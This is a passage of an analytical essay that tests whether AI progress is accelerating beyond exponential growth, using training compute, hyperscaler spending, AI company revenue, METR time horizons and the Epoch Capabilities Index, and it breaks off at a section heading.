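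The change around 2010 shows how a switch between two exponentials can look like a hyperbola. An analyst in 2022 could have taken the doubling time to be 21.3 months in 1981, the middle of the first era, and 5.7 months in 2016. That is a fall of 15.6 months in 35 years. At that rate, the doubling time would reach zero in about 2029, with B at about 0.05.

Later data contradict this hyperbola. It implies that training compute was doubling about every 2.6 months in 2023, or growing 25-fold a year. Epoch AI finds growth of about 5-fold a year since 2020. That estimate covers only leading language models, but the difference is much larger than the estimate's range. Growth in training compute sped up once, around 2010, and has been fairly constant since.

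Training compute has grown partly because training runs have become longer, and that source of growth may soon end. The length of runs has increased by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. If the other sources of growth continued unchanged, training compute would then grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of 5.

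### Estimates for undisclosed training runs

Developers no longer publish the training compute of most leading models, so outsiders have to estimate it. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated that the training run used between 40,000 and 100,000 chips and lasted between 90 and 165 days. The two high values together give 4.6 times as much chip time as the two low ones, a difference equivalent to 11 months of growth in training compute at the current trend.

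Some disagreements are wider. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a suggestion that xAI had completed a run of 10^27 calculations, while other estimates were closer to 10^26. An error of that size matters most at the end of a series. If the record run grew exactly fivefold every year for six years, and an analyst overstated the last run by a factor of ten, the best-fitting quadratic would show growth speeding up from 2.5 times a year to 19 times a year.

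Epoch AI filled some gaps in the compute data by working backwards from performance. It inferred the compute of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from benchmark scores, and listed GPT-4.1 as a speculative case partly because the model outperformed GPT-4.5. These are reasonable guesses, but researchers can't use them to test whether more compute improves performance, because Epoch assumed that it does when making them.

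The largest training run is also not always the latest. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* notes that GPT-5 broke OpenAI's pattern of using about 100 times more compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* described data on closed models since early 2025 as limited. The trend "since 2020" therefore provides little information about the past year or two.

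### Capital spending by cloud companies

The cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, which accounts for about 78% of the growth in training compute on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from cheaper computation. Tests for acceleration in training compute therefore mostly measure whether spending is accelerating.

The largest sums come from hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest cloud data centres. The table uses annual totals from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The 2026 figure is partly an estimate because the year has not ended.

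| Year | Capital spending (billions of dollars) | Growth on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 97 | – |
| 2021 | 131 | 35% |
| 2022 | 159 | 21% |
| 2023 | 154 | −3% |
| 2024 | 241 | 56% |
| 2025 | 416 | 73% |
| 2026 | 777 | 87% |

Growth in spending fell for two years and then rose for three. Only the last three growth rates come from the AI boom, and they are not independent, because a few companies account for all the spending, compete for the same customers, and plan data centres years ahead. Quarterly figures add little information, because one long-term plan can determine many quarters of spending.

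The acceleration in total spending could also come from a changing mix of AI and ordinary spending, even if growth in AI spending is slowing. Hyperscalers bought servers, buildings and, in Amazon's case, warehouses before the AI boom. If this ordinary spending had stayed at $150 billion a year, roughly its level in 2022 and 2023, the remainder would be $91 billion in 2024, $266 billion in 2025 and $627 billion in 2026. Growth in the remainder would then slow from 2.9-fold in 2025 to 2.4-fold in 2026. It would also slow for any other constant level of ordinary spending above about $76 billion, which is less than the companies spent in 2020.

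Whether growth rose in 2026 or held steady also depends on how spending is counted. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* found steady growth of 70% a year and extended the trend to $770 billion for 2026. Vanguard's figure is very close, at $777 billion, so the exponential trend predicted well out of sample. Epoch AI's method counts new finance leases as well as cash spending, and implies about $450 billion for 2025 instead of $416 billion. From that higher base, $777 billion would be a 73% rise, close to the old trend.

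The latest quarterly figures also suggest fairly steady growth for the largest companies together. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. The next table compares this growth with CFO Dive's growth rates for the third quarter of 2025. The combined rate for 2025 and Microsoft's rate for 2026 are calculated from the other figures.

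| Company | Growth on the year, third quarter of 2025 | Growth on the year, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 60% | 118% |
| Google | 85% | 114% |
| Microsoft | 75% | about 30% |
| Meta | 111% | 80% |
| All four | about 77% | 84% |

Growth sped up at two companies and slowed at two. The four expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, up from the $640 billion or more they indicated in January. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027, about 37% more than in 2026. In the analyst forecasts that Vanguard collected, total hyperscaler spending reaches about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays roughly level, which is closer to an S-curve than an exponential.

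Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, in a surge led by Nvidia's H100 chip, but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A data series that began in 2024 would not show this slowdown.

### Revenue of the leading AI companies

Revenue growth has sped up more clearly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) combines the recent revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, converted to an annual rate. The total was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion that August. It therefore grew at annual rates of 3.1, 4.7 and then 7.5 times. Combining the companies' revenue removes the effect of customers switching between them.

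This series has four points, which give three growth rates, and starting it earlier would change its shape. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, and threefold in 2024. You and Bye suggest that coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks, may have caused a similar burst around the end of 2025. Growth may have slowed within 2026, since revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again.

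Anthropic's quarter-on-quarter revenue growth fell from 144% to 47% in a single quarter. Its revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Over a year, the earlier growth rate would multiply revenue by 35, and the later rate would multiply it by less than 5. Third-quarter revenue was still more than 1,000% higher than a year earlier, because that comparison includes the rapid growth of the preceding quarters.

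An earlier slowdown proved temporary. Epoch AI's *Anthropic could surpass OpenAI* found that Anthropic had grown tenfold a year since reaching $1 billion in annual revenue, but only sevenfold a year since July 2025. Its annualised revenue then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Neither that slowdown nor the latest one is good evidence of a lasting change. However, MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) quotes Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company says it does not expect growth "at comparable rates".

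### The loop between capability, revenue and compute

You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI earns more revenue, companies spend the revenue on more compute, and the compute makes AI better. A simple model shows when this would lead to a blow-up. Let K be the stock of compute, and suppose that revenue is proportional to K^η, so η measures how strongly revenue responds to compute. If companies spend a fixed share of revenue on new compute at a constant price, then

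dK/dt = s·K^η

This is the growth equation with B = η − 1. The loop produces superexponential growth only if doubling the stock of compute more than doubles revenue.

A crude estimate of η is the logarithm of revenue's growth factor divided by the logarithm of compute's. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, and its revenue has grown by a factor of 3.4 a year since reaching $1 billion, which gives an η of 0.88 and a B of −0.12. Anthropic's revenue was 12.3 times higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while its spending on compute and infrastructure was 4.8 times higher, which gives an η of about 1.6 and a B of about 0.6.

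The estimates for the two companies therefore support opposite conclusions about blow-up, and neither isolates the effect of compute. Over the same period, developers improved their software and products, customers had more time to adopt AI, and Anthropic won business from OpenAI. A growing market could raise both revenue and spending on compute even if extra compute did not improve capability. To measure the loop, an analyst would need changes in compute that did not result from changes in demand.

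The order of events is hard to interpret because companies build data centres for the revenue they expect to earn, so spending can accelerate before revenue does, or even if revenue never does. By September 2026 Anthropic had committed about $895 billion to future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, after earning $33.2 billion in nine months. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Such plans could reflect good knowledge of a real feedback loop, but investors in a bubble would make similar plans.

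Investment booms have accelerated and then ended before. S&P Global (2026) describes a cycle in which companies keep investing as borrowing becomes more expensive, until the next investment no longer returns more than it costs to finance, and spending then falls. The current boom also began with unusually large cash reserves. In 2021, companies in the S&P 500 stock index held cash worth 3.3 times their annual capital spending, and they have been drawing it down since, partly to fund AI. By drawing on savings, companies can increase spending faster than their income grows for a while, even without a feedback loop.

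Prices and accounting distort the series too. The cost of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, so some of the extra spending bought no extra compute. Anthropic reported paying significantly more for compute under short-term contracts than under its long-term deals. It also reported that price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. When customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share. Meta is paying 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas and will lease the finished buildings, which may keep part of the investment out of its reported capital spending.

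### The ceiling set by the size of the economy

A small sector can grow much faster than the economy with little effect on anything else, but only until its share becomes large. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that total capital spending on AI would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year, which is almost 1% of world output and 3% of US output. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is about a tenth of that spending.

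The table shows how long these series could keep growing before reaching 10% and 100% of world output, if the world economy grew by 5% a year in nominal terms.

| Series | Share of world output in 2026 | Growth per year | Years until 10% | Years until 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending on AI | 1% | 1.7 times | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.1% | 3 times | 4.4 | 6.6 |
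| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.1% | 7.5 times | 2.3 | 3.5 |

Revenue is not a true share of output, since part of it pays for other companies' products, but the calculation gives the right order of magnitude. Whether growth is exponential or hyperbolic, it has to slow within a few years unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. Capital spending would equal world output after fewer than seven doublings, so most of the rise that a hyperbola predicts before its blow-up date could never appear in the data.

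Spending would reach narrower limits, such as companies' revenue, sooner. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) put hyperscalers' capital spending at $127 billion in the second quarter of 2025, or 18% of their revenue. Spending was growing by 72% a year, while revenue had been growing by about 10%. If both rates continued, spending would exceed revenue in 2029. The strain is already visible in the combined free cash flow (the money left after running costs and investment) of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which fell by 70% to $62 billion over the year to September 2026.

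Companies could borrow more or divert investment from other industries, but both sources are limited too. S&P Global cites forecasts that five companies will account for 52% of all capital spending in the S&P 500 by 2028, up from 30% in 2025 and 13% in 2020, and a share above 50% cannot double.

The leading AI developers can also temporarily speed up their growth in compute by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic had about 15–20% of it at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world total triples, a 20% share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is still rising fourfold a year, so this phase has not ended.

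Once it does, keeping compute growing fourfold a year would require spending to rise 2.7-fold a year, with chips improving by 49% a year. Spending would go from $1 trillion in 2027 to $19 trillion in 2030, more than half of current US output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI speeds up economic growth dramatically.

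## The length of tasks that AI can complete

Computing power and money are inputs to AI, and either could grow faster without the models improving any faster. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what the models can do. It has risen from about two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about a working week for the leading models of late 2026. Growth has sped up over that period, since the horizon used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four months or less. It is much less clear that growth is still speeding up, as a superexponential curve requires.

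### How METR builds the series

METR uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark as passed or failed. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, people had up to eight hours and failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took when checking the task.

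Each AI model then attempts each task, currently six times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's probability of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here h is the model's time horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. The horizon therefore describes task difficulty, not how long a model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete.

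GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points give the curve a β of about 0.57, so each doubling of task length cut the odds of success by about 43%. Because two numbers fix the whole curve, the 50% and 80% horizons are not independent measurements. METR (2026) warns that better performance on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, since the extra successes flatten the curve.

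The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line to the points. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the horizons are estimated without using release dates, so the method does not assume exponential growth.

### From seven months to about four

METR introduced the measure in March 2025, in a paper led by Thomas Kwa, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR also tested linear and hyperbolic growth, and reports that exponential growth fitted the data much better than either.

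That comparison counts against a strong scale effect, but not necessarily a weak one. The horizon grew 1,500-fold between GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 with a horizon of 50 minutes. For a hyperbola with B = 1 to grow that much, the time left before blow-up must shrink by the same factor, from six years to about a day and a half. Such a curve would have risen only from two seconds to four by March 2022, when GPT-3.5 reached 36 seconds. A hyperbola with B = 0.1 through the same endpoints gives 43 seconds for that month, and an exponential gives 84. One model isn't enough to choose between these last two curves, but the weakly hyperbolic one clearly can't be dismissed.

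In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which kept the method but enlarged the task suite from 170 tasks to 228. The estimated doubling time for recent models was a little over four months. The table shows the change using a few leading models. Its doubling times are approximate because it mixes figures from both versions of the suite.

| Models compared | Rise in time horizon | Months between releases | Doubling time in months |
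|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | 2 seconds to 4 minutes | 49 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2023–2025) | 4 minutes to 50 minutes | 23 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6 (2025–2026) | 50 minutes to 12 hours | 11 | 3.0 |

Some forecasts of time horizons were too low and others were too high. Ajeya Cotra of METR writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 had reached more than half of that by February. AI 2027's superexponential line was too high. According to a reading in a reply to tdo, it predicted an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, while METR's figure for Opus 4.6 a few weeks later was 1 hour 3 minutes. This miss is stronger evidence against the line's pace than against its shape, because shortening each doubling by 10% makes little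 difference in the first year.

By spring 2026 the tasks were too easy to measure the leading models reliably. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. It judged the results consistent with progress roughly on trend, based partly on extra information from Anthropic.

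METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It finds that some capabilities continue to grow exponentially. The tasks it adds should take people far longer than the original ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

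An earlier analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, had estimated that task length grew tenfold a year, which gives the same doubling time of 3.6 months. The agreement between the two estimates fits a switch to a faster exponential around 2024 better than it fits doubling times that keep shrinking. However, the tasks used to measure the models changed just as the newest models arrived, so the estimates are only roughly comparable.

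### Four curves that fit the same data

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) is the most detailed test of the trend's shape. METR first estimates each AI model's horizon and then fits a trend to the estimates. Moss did both at once, using the kind of statistical model from educational testing that Epoch AI uses for its capabilities index. In this model, a task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of the time it takes a human, plus a random amount because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

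Moss then let the AI models' ability follow four paths over time. A linear path means the time horizon grows exponentially. A quadratic path makes the growth superexponential, and a power law allows growth slower or faster than exponential. The fourth path is an S-curve that levels off at a maximum ability.

All four fit the main dataset, the models measured under Time Horizon 1.1, almost equally well. Their leave-one-out scores differed by at most about six points, and the calibration of their predictions was nearly identical. But their forecasts differed widely. The table gives the dates at which the first three reach two thresholds, and omits the S-curve because it almost never reaches either. The second threshold comes from the AI Futures Project's forecast of an automated coder.

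| Path of ability | One-month horizon: mean date and 95% range | 125-year horizon: mean date and 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |

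Going from one-month tasks to 125-year tasks takes about 10.6 doublings. On the linear path, these doublings take 46 months in total, or 4.4 months each, close to the 4.3 months Moss estimated from the data. On the quadratic path, they take 25 months, or 2.4 months each. The faster pace comes almost entirely from extending a slight bend in the existing data.

Moss also tried a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date, called the blow-up date. His Bayesian analysis started with a prior, a range of plausible dates chosen before looking at the data, which the data could then narrow or shift. The data hardly changed this range, so any blow-up date Moss reported would have reflected his starting assumptions.

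Although the curves scored similarly, the estimated exponent in the power-law fit was on the superexponential side, and Moss concluded that the data did not support slower-than-exponential growth under that model. The scores are also a weak test of how ability changed over time, because they measure how well a fit predicts success on individual tasks, which depends much more on how hard each task is.

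Kwa replied that METR had data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that most of the curves would probably fit the earlier trend badly. He guessed that the linear path and a power law just above it would fit the whole period best. When Moss refitted the curves to all the data, their scores differed by at most about three points, so the longer record did not distinguish between them either. It did show a bend in the trend, at about the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, that no single smooth curve followed well.

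That bend matters for the choice between exponential and superexponential growth. Two straight lines that meet in 2024 would account for the faster growth without predicting further acceleration, while a smooth curve spreads the change over the whole period and continues it into the future. Moss would have liked to try two lines with a break at about the release of OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, but the programs took too long to run for him to include this in the refit.

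Kwa and Moss also disagreed about the 80% horizon. Moss estimated that the 80% horizon for a randomly chosen task is roughly a tenth of METR's figure, because the hardest tasks of each length lower the average success rate. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. The dispute matters little for the shape of growth, since dividing every horizon by ten would lower the line on a logarithmic plot without bending it.

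### A plateau that did not arrive

Ge and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from a similar set of horizons. They fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models, the last of which was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025, and estimated that the inflection point was 6 June 2025.

Ge and colleagues' result depends on how they measured errors. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the time horizons, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues instead minimised squared errors in minutes. Their S-curve's typical error is about five minutes, which is small for a model with a two-hour horizon but more than 150 times GPT-2's horizon. The early models therefore had almost no influence on the curve, and the few most recent ones determined its shape.

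The S-curve also implies a ceiling, because a logistic curve reaches half its maximum at its inflection point, here June 2025. The leading models released just before and just after that date were o3, with a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, and Grok 4, with 1 hour 50 minutes. The horizon should therefore never have risen much above three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 but not included in the paper's data, had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, the month the paper appeared, and the models of late 2026 have horizons more than ten times the ceiling.

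Ge and colleagues put more emphasis on a second model, which treats progress as the product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The base term represents gains from larger models and more training data. The reasoning term is zero except for models trained to reason before answering. Each term follows its own S-curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their contributions. In the fitted version, base capability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Once both curves flatten, total progress stalls unless there is another breakthrough.

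This equation can produce a temporary acceleration because it adds 1 to the reasoning term. A plain product of logistic curves can only slow down on a logarithmic scale, because the proportional growth rate of each curve always falls. With the 1 added, the bracket stays close to 1 while reasoning is weak and contributes almost no growth. As reasoning improves, the bracket adds its own growth to that of the base. The equation can therefore produce the burst after 2024 without feedback from AI to AI research.

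This model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and levelled off afterwards. Doubling GPT-5's August 2025 horizon every seven months gives a little under seven hours for July 2026. Opus 4.6 was already well above that five months earlier, and by November the leading models were at about six times that figure. The predicted slowdown has not appeared, at least on tasks that a program can grade.

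This counts against the fitted dates but not against the idea of successive technologies. A third technology could have arrived, or reasoning could have had much more room to improve than the 2025 data suggested. Ge and colleagues said that progress would plateau only if breakthroughs stopped, and that data alone could not rule out either continued growth or a plateau. METR avoided S-curves because their ceilings are hard to estimate from early growth.

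### How much weight a superexponential fit deserves

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, argued that it was unreasonable to give a superexponential fit to METR's 50% horizons more than about 5% weight. He accepted that AI systems could change the trend by speeding up AI research, but he did not think the existing measurements justified a superexponential curve without that feedback.

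One of the forecasters behind AI 2027 replied that they mostly agreed with Hilton about how little the past data showed. Their forecast gave equal weight to exponential and superexponential growth, but mainly for conceptual reasons. They argued that people seem to have general skills that let them do projects of any length. If an AI system acquired those skills, moving from one-year to two-year projects might require less progress than moving from one-day to two-day projects. Hilton did not find this argument convincing, and the forecaster named it as their main disagreement. Another commenter thought a better argument was that an AI system superior to people at everything should have an infinite horizon.

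The AI 2027 forecasters had also published a version in which growth is exponential at first and becomes superexponential after some point. They considered dropping it as too ad hoc. Fitting a curve to past horizons could not test this version, because it is identical to an exponential until the switch.

In the year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release, exponential and superexponential growth gave nearly the same forecast. Starting from a horizon of 50 minutes and a seven-month doubling time, exponential growth predicts a horizon of 2.6 hours for February 2026. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the prediction is 2.7 hours. METR measured about 12 hours. Both forecasts failed because the starting growth rate was much too low, and considering a wider range of starting rates would have improved the forecast more than assuming superexponential growth.

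Hilton's conclusion therefore still holds, at least for extrapolation, even though growth later accelerated. The horizons up to early 2025 gave no reliable sign of when the growth rate would change or by how much. The acceleration since then strengthens the case for a superexponential curve only if the newest horizons are accurate enough to show that growth is still accelerating.

### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

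METR can estimate a time horizon most precisely when it has many tasks close to that length. The tasks in the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). According to a comment on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon*, only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range that the leading models' time horizons moved through in 2025. Those between two and four hours were mostly in cybersecurity, so a model's skill in that one field could shift its measured time horizon.

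If a model has an even chance of succeeding on each of 14 tasks, the standard error of its success rate is about 13 percentage points. Near the middle of GPT-5's success curve, 13 points correspond to almost one doubling of task length. By this rough calculation, an unlucky selection of tasks could change the horizon by nearly a factor of two. Performance on shorter and longer tasks reduces the error somewhat, but only if the fitted curve has the right form.

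Running each task more often doesn't help much, because models tend to either succeed or fail on every attempt at a given task. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. METR's standard curve would have predicted about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

Claude Opus 4.5, for example, has a published time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, according to a comment on *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025). The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, which is equivalent to 15 months of progress at a doubling time of 4.3 months.

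The human times are uncertain too. METR had to estimate them for 29% of the 228 tasks, and long tasks were more likely to need estimates. The statistician who replied to Moss recalled that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had measured times. The statistician had also heard that, for tasks with both an estimated and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

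*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through to the final results, which widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that affects all task lengths equally moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

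Errors that grow with task length are more harmful. ErnestScribbler could not test one important possible source of them, whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks. A distortion that grew by the same percentage with every doubling of task length would change the doubling time but leave the trend straight. But if the distortion affected only the longest tasks, it would bend the trend, because only the newest models' results depend heavily on those tasks.

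Nguyen and Fithian raise a deeper problem with using human time as the scale. They estimated an ability score for each model without converting it into minutes. Once rescaled, the scores almost exactly reproduced METR's plot. METR's horizons may therefore track general ability on the task suite more closely than they track the length of task a model can complete. Between 2 and 30 minutes, task difficulty also hardly rises and the time horizon jumps. The same could happen again with tasks longer than the 30 hours that the older suite covered.

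Replacing the fixed 50% threshold with a comparison to people, who also fail more often on longer tasks, makes an even larger difference. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses such a measure. The horizon in its title is about 840,000 years, for a model whose usual horizon is a matter of hours. Its author accepted that the estimates were sensitive to the human data, and a stronger set of human results moved the estimated date for matching people from early to late 2026.

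### Why the newest models matter most

Errors at the recent end of a series distort an estimate of curvature the most. Suppose again that 12 models are released at even intervals over three years and that growth is exactly exponential, with a doubling time of four months, but that only the newest model's horizon is overstated, by a factor of two.

A quadratic fitted to the 12 points will show acceleration that does not exist, with the doubling time falling from 4.6 months at the start to 3.2 months at the end. The newest point has more than twice as much influence on the curvature as the point before it. The oldest point has as much influence as the newest, by symmetry, but the forecast starts at the recent end, where the quadratic also overstates the level and the growth rate. Two years after the last model, the quadratic's forecast is 6.4 times too high, compared with 1.5 times for a straight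 line fitted to the same points.

METR's errors have been largest for the most recent models. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) explains that results became more sensitive to analysis choices as models approached the limit of the task suite. METR had made a mistake with regularisation, a technique that pulls estimates away from extreme values. Correcting it in March 2026 cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. The correction is modest compared with the range for Opus 4.5, but it shows that one analysis choice can affect the trend's slope and curvature as well as its level.

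The date at which the horizon would become infinite is even more sensitive to measurement error. Suppose the doubling time was 4.3 months when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, and each later doubling took a fixed percentage less time than the last. For the horizon to reach 12 hours with Opus 4.6, that percentage has to be about 26%, and the horizon becomes infinite in July 2026. That month has passed, and METR's November figures were finite. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was six hours instead of 12, the percentage is only 8%, and the horizon becomes infinite in August 2029.

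The 80% horizons give a reason to doubt the newest 50% figures. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon, while the ratio for Opus 4.6 was about 14, using METR's figures from before the March correction. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noted that the 50% and 80% horizons had historically risen together, and one suggested that measurement noise had inflated the recent 50% estimates.

Growth in the 80% time horizon accelerated much less over the same period. METR's figures rise from about one minute for GPT-4 to 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 63 minutes for Opus 4.6. The doubling time fell from 6.0 months over the first interval to 5.5 months over the second, while at 50% success it fell from 6.4 months to 3.0. The 80% figures are not independent of the 50% figures, and a flatter success curve automatically widens the gap between the two horizons. But an analyst following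 only the 80% horizon would have seen little sign in early 2026 that growth was speeding up.

### Work that a program cannot mark

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite test of success, which most work lacks. METR has found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program marks it. The November update therefore included tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful, as Newsroom America reports. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

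The gap is also large in company data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research work. Naam uses capability scores to extrapolate an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have if it had followed METR's trend.

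These figures measure different things. Some requests in real work may be impossible, and if more than a fifth were, no model could reach 80% success, so none would have an 80% horizon. Naam's benchmark figure is also an extrapolation, not a measurement by METR. The slower growth is more relevant to the shape of progress than the difference in level, but four months of data is too little to show whether growth is exponential.

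## Capability indexes and the comparison of eight curves

METR's time horizon depends on a single set of tasks, most of which are now too easy for the leading models. A capability index pools results from many benchmarks, so researchers can add harder ones as older ones become too easy. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the pace of progress has roughly doubled since 2024. The arrival of reasoning models explains this better than a gradual acceleration does, but the record scores of late 2026 are higher than a steady pace since they arrived would predict.

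### How an index combines benchmarks

Developers and evaluators rarely test every model on the same benchmarks. The ECI's formula comes from item response theory, which solves the same problem for pupils who sit different exams by estimating the pupils' ability and the exams' difficulty together. Under the formula, a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope (α in the formula), which test designers call discrimination, determines how quickly the score changes as ability moves away from that point. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model therefore has to gain about 35 points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI.

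Suppose two benchmarks have slopes of 0.1 and difficulties of 130 and 150. Model A scores 50% on the easier one, so its ability is 130. Model B scores 88% on the easier one and 50% on the harder one, and both results put its ability at 150. Model C scores 73% on the harder one, so its ability is 160. Models A and C have no benchmark in common, but B's results show that C is 30 points ahead of A. In practice nobody knows the difficulties and slopes beforehand, so a computer estimates them together with the abilities. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models.

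Epoch AI doesn't use release dates or training compute in this calculation, so a bend in the index over time does not come from an assumption about growth. But the index is not an independent check on METR's results. Ho and colleagues found that their version of the index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizon. Both measures include many coding tasks, so a change in how developers train models to code would affect both.

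A single number also hides differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on an index of mathematics benchmarks but 164 on an index of software engineering benchmarks, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

The index is least precise for models that score close to 100% on most benchmarks. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about noise, a score of 95% gives an estimate of a model's ability about 2.3 times less precise than a score of 50% does, and a score of 99% gives one about five times less precise. A perfect score would imply infinite ability, so Epoch AI lowers it to 99.9% before fitting. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) points out that this adjustment affects the results. Perfect scores are most common among the strongest models, so the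 problem is worst at the recent end of the series, where errors distort curvature most.

### Epoch AI's test of April 2026

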